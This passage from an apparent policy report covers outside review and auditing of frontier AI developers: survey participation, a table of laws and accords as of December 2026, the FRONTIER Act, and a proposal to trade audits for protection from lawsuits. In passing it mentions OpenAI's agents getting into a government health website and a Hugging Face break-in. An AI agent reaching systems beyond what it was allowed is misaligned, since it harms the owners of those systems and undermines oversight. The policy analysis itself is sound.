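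But Meta did sign the White House accord, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "a start", and it answered the latest AI Safety Index survey. It seems more willing to describe its own practices and hire its own auditor than to accept standards that others write, which fits Zuckerberg's view that safety is each company's responsibility.

Refusals also distort the public's view of the industry. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, the five developers that answered the survey averaged 1.83, the four that didn't averaged 0.58, and all nine averaged 1.27. A review of only the five that answered would have made the industry look much safer than the full index did. Some of the gap between the two groups exists because the index gives credit for answering and has less evidence on companies that don't, but these factors probably don't explain all of it.

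A review body can reduce this bias by rating the published frameworks of companies that refuse to take part, and by not publishing an industry average that covers only the companies that volunteer. Reviewers still wouldn't have access inside Meta unless a law required it or Meta changed its mind.

### What the law required in December 2026

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it provides for outside review |
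|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code, with a binding law behind it | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State law | Compulsory outside audits |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Private verifiers licensed by the government |
| Australia's plan | Announced, with no draft law | Compulsory independent evaluation |
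| White House accord | Signed by six companies, not binding | An outside auditor hired by each company |
| Paris call | Signed by six governments and ten companies, enforcement unclear | Some independent testing |
| Dumfries House Principles | Signed by several developers, legal force unclear | No known review procedure |

The EU code links voluntary review to law most closely. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, report to the European Commission on its riskiest models and normally bring in independent evaluators. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the AI Act and find its own way to prove that it does. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

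SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies have most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks, and Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits that a developer can't simply decline.

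Another California measure, AB 1405, deals with the auditors, and provides for a public register of them and rules on their independence.

Congress could override some of these laws. In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verifiers, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton points out that this design leaves a gap, because nobody has to decide before a release whether to block it.

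The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

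Australia announced its plan on 10 November, the same day it released a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could penalise those that didn't comply. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet said which companies the rules would cover, when they would start or what an independent evaluation would involve.

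The newest voluntary agreements are less precise than any of these laws. On 3 December the White House and the six companies in its accord set deadlines for some of the accord's promises. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

Accounts differ on how firm these dates are. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them binding, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord itself as "nonbinding". Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a date, so it is safer to treat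 them all as targets.

The companies that signed the Paris call agreed to follow common technical standards and to shut systems down when things go wrong, BetaKit reports. Canada, France and four other governments signed too, but the United States and China did not. The standards could become a benchmark for peer review if the signatories write them.

The Dumfries House Principles would be harder to use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed these ten principles in December, two months after King Charles hosted a meeting about them in Scotland. In one, they promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". A reviewer would need a much more specific commitment to decide whether a company had broken it.

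### Trading oversight for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes giving developers a legal incentive to accept review. Under his plan, the government licenses several private bodies that write safety standards. A developer may choose one of these bodies to audit it every year. In return, nobody can sue the developer for harm that a user causes by misusing its models. The government checks the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

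A developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully, is grossly negligent, or stops meeting the standards. Even a protected developer remains liable for harm from its own use of a model. The protection would probably not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

Whether a developer joins depends on how much it fears lawsuits. Suppose it faces a 2% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion over a user's misuse. Protection from that liability is worth about $20 million a year, so the developer gains by joining if the audits and required improvements cost $15 million a year. If the chance is only 1%, the protection is worth $10 million and the developer stays out. The offer therefore appeals most to the developers at greatest risk of misuse lawsuits, which are often the ones that most need a review.

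Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because a technology with so many uses would otherwise expose its provider to claims over almost anything. But an AI developer can do much more than a phone company to prevent misuse. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and, if it runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for suspicious customers.

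Ball answers that the private bodies would require such precautions before anyone got hurt. The proposal therefore depends on whether these bodies would make developers at least as careful as the fear of a lawsuit would. If they were too lenient, developers would take less care, and victims could recover money only from the user, who may be unable to pay.

Ball proposes that if the government revokes a certifying body's licence, every company the body certified should lose its protection from lawsuits. The rule is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, and it gives careful companies a reason to avoid a careless one. But officials might hesitate to revoke a licence even if the body deserved it. If one body had certified Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once.

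Ball mentions a variation that looks safer, which would give full protection only when damage is below a threshold such as $500 million. Above that, courts would either presume that a certified developer had been careful unless the claimant proved otherwise, or give it no protection at all. Developers would get certainty about ordinary misuse but could still be held liable for the severe harms that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

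A California bill, SB 813, proposed much the same idea in 2025. As introduced, it would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. The FRONTIER Act also uses licensed private verifiers, but makes review compulsory for the developers it covers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, supports the act. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which could benefit from the protection he proposed, though this doesn't settle whether his argument is right.

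### Does voluntary review prepare the law or delay it?

Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary practice that prepared the way for law. By the time California required them of large developers in 2026, legislators could read a dozen frameworks to see what companies could commit to. Wildeford describes a similar path in aviation, where airlines tried out safety practices that later became the basis for regulation.

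A bad rule can also last a long time. Wildeford gives the example of an American environmental law whose slow reviews have delayed clean energy projects. Voluntary reviews can show which records matter and which tests are a waste of time before a legislature requires them by law. They also train reviewers. If a government required audits when only a handful of teams could do them properly, companies would probably get a lot of paperwork and little scrutiny.

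The argument that voluntary review delays law starts from the speed of AI progress. Wildeford, who supports voluntary commitments as a first step, points out that the aviation industry had decades to turn its practices into rules, while AI systems can go from guessing at a task to outperforming people within two or three years. People in aviation could also learn from crashes, but a sufficiently severe AI accident might leave nobody able to write new rules.

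Voluntary schemes can also give politicians a reason to delay legislation. Duball calls the White House accord a stopgap for federal legislation, and President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed it. Sexton notes that a company can leave a review it dislikes. By then, the accord has already reduced the pressure for a law.

The delay would be worse if Congress stopped the states from acting in the meantime. An earlier federal draft would have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on how developers build models. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told a panel in December that three years would be "a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

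Whether voluntary reviews do more to improve regulation or to help its opponents probably depends on what the reviews make public. If METR publishes evidence that a developer's tests were too weak, a legislator can use it to write a better rule. If an auditor reports privately to the company that hired it, the legislator learns only that an audit took place, but a politician who opposes regulation can still cite the audit as proof that the industry is regulating itself.

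Making audits compulsory wouldn't solve every problem. Environmental audits in Gujarat were compulsory, but most of the reports were misleading while factories chose and paid their auditors. Sexton supports mandatory vetting but warns that verifiers paid by developers could become rubber stamps. He also thinks CAISI, the US government's testing centre, needs at least $100 million a year, compared with the $15 million it has.

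A legislature could pass an audit requirement now that takes effect in two years, and use the voluntary reviews published before then to settle the details. The fixed date would limit how long the reviews delay the audits. Developers would have a reason to take part early, because they could show which checks work and refusing would only postpone their first audit.
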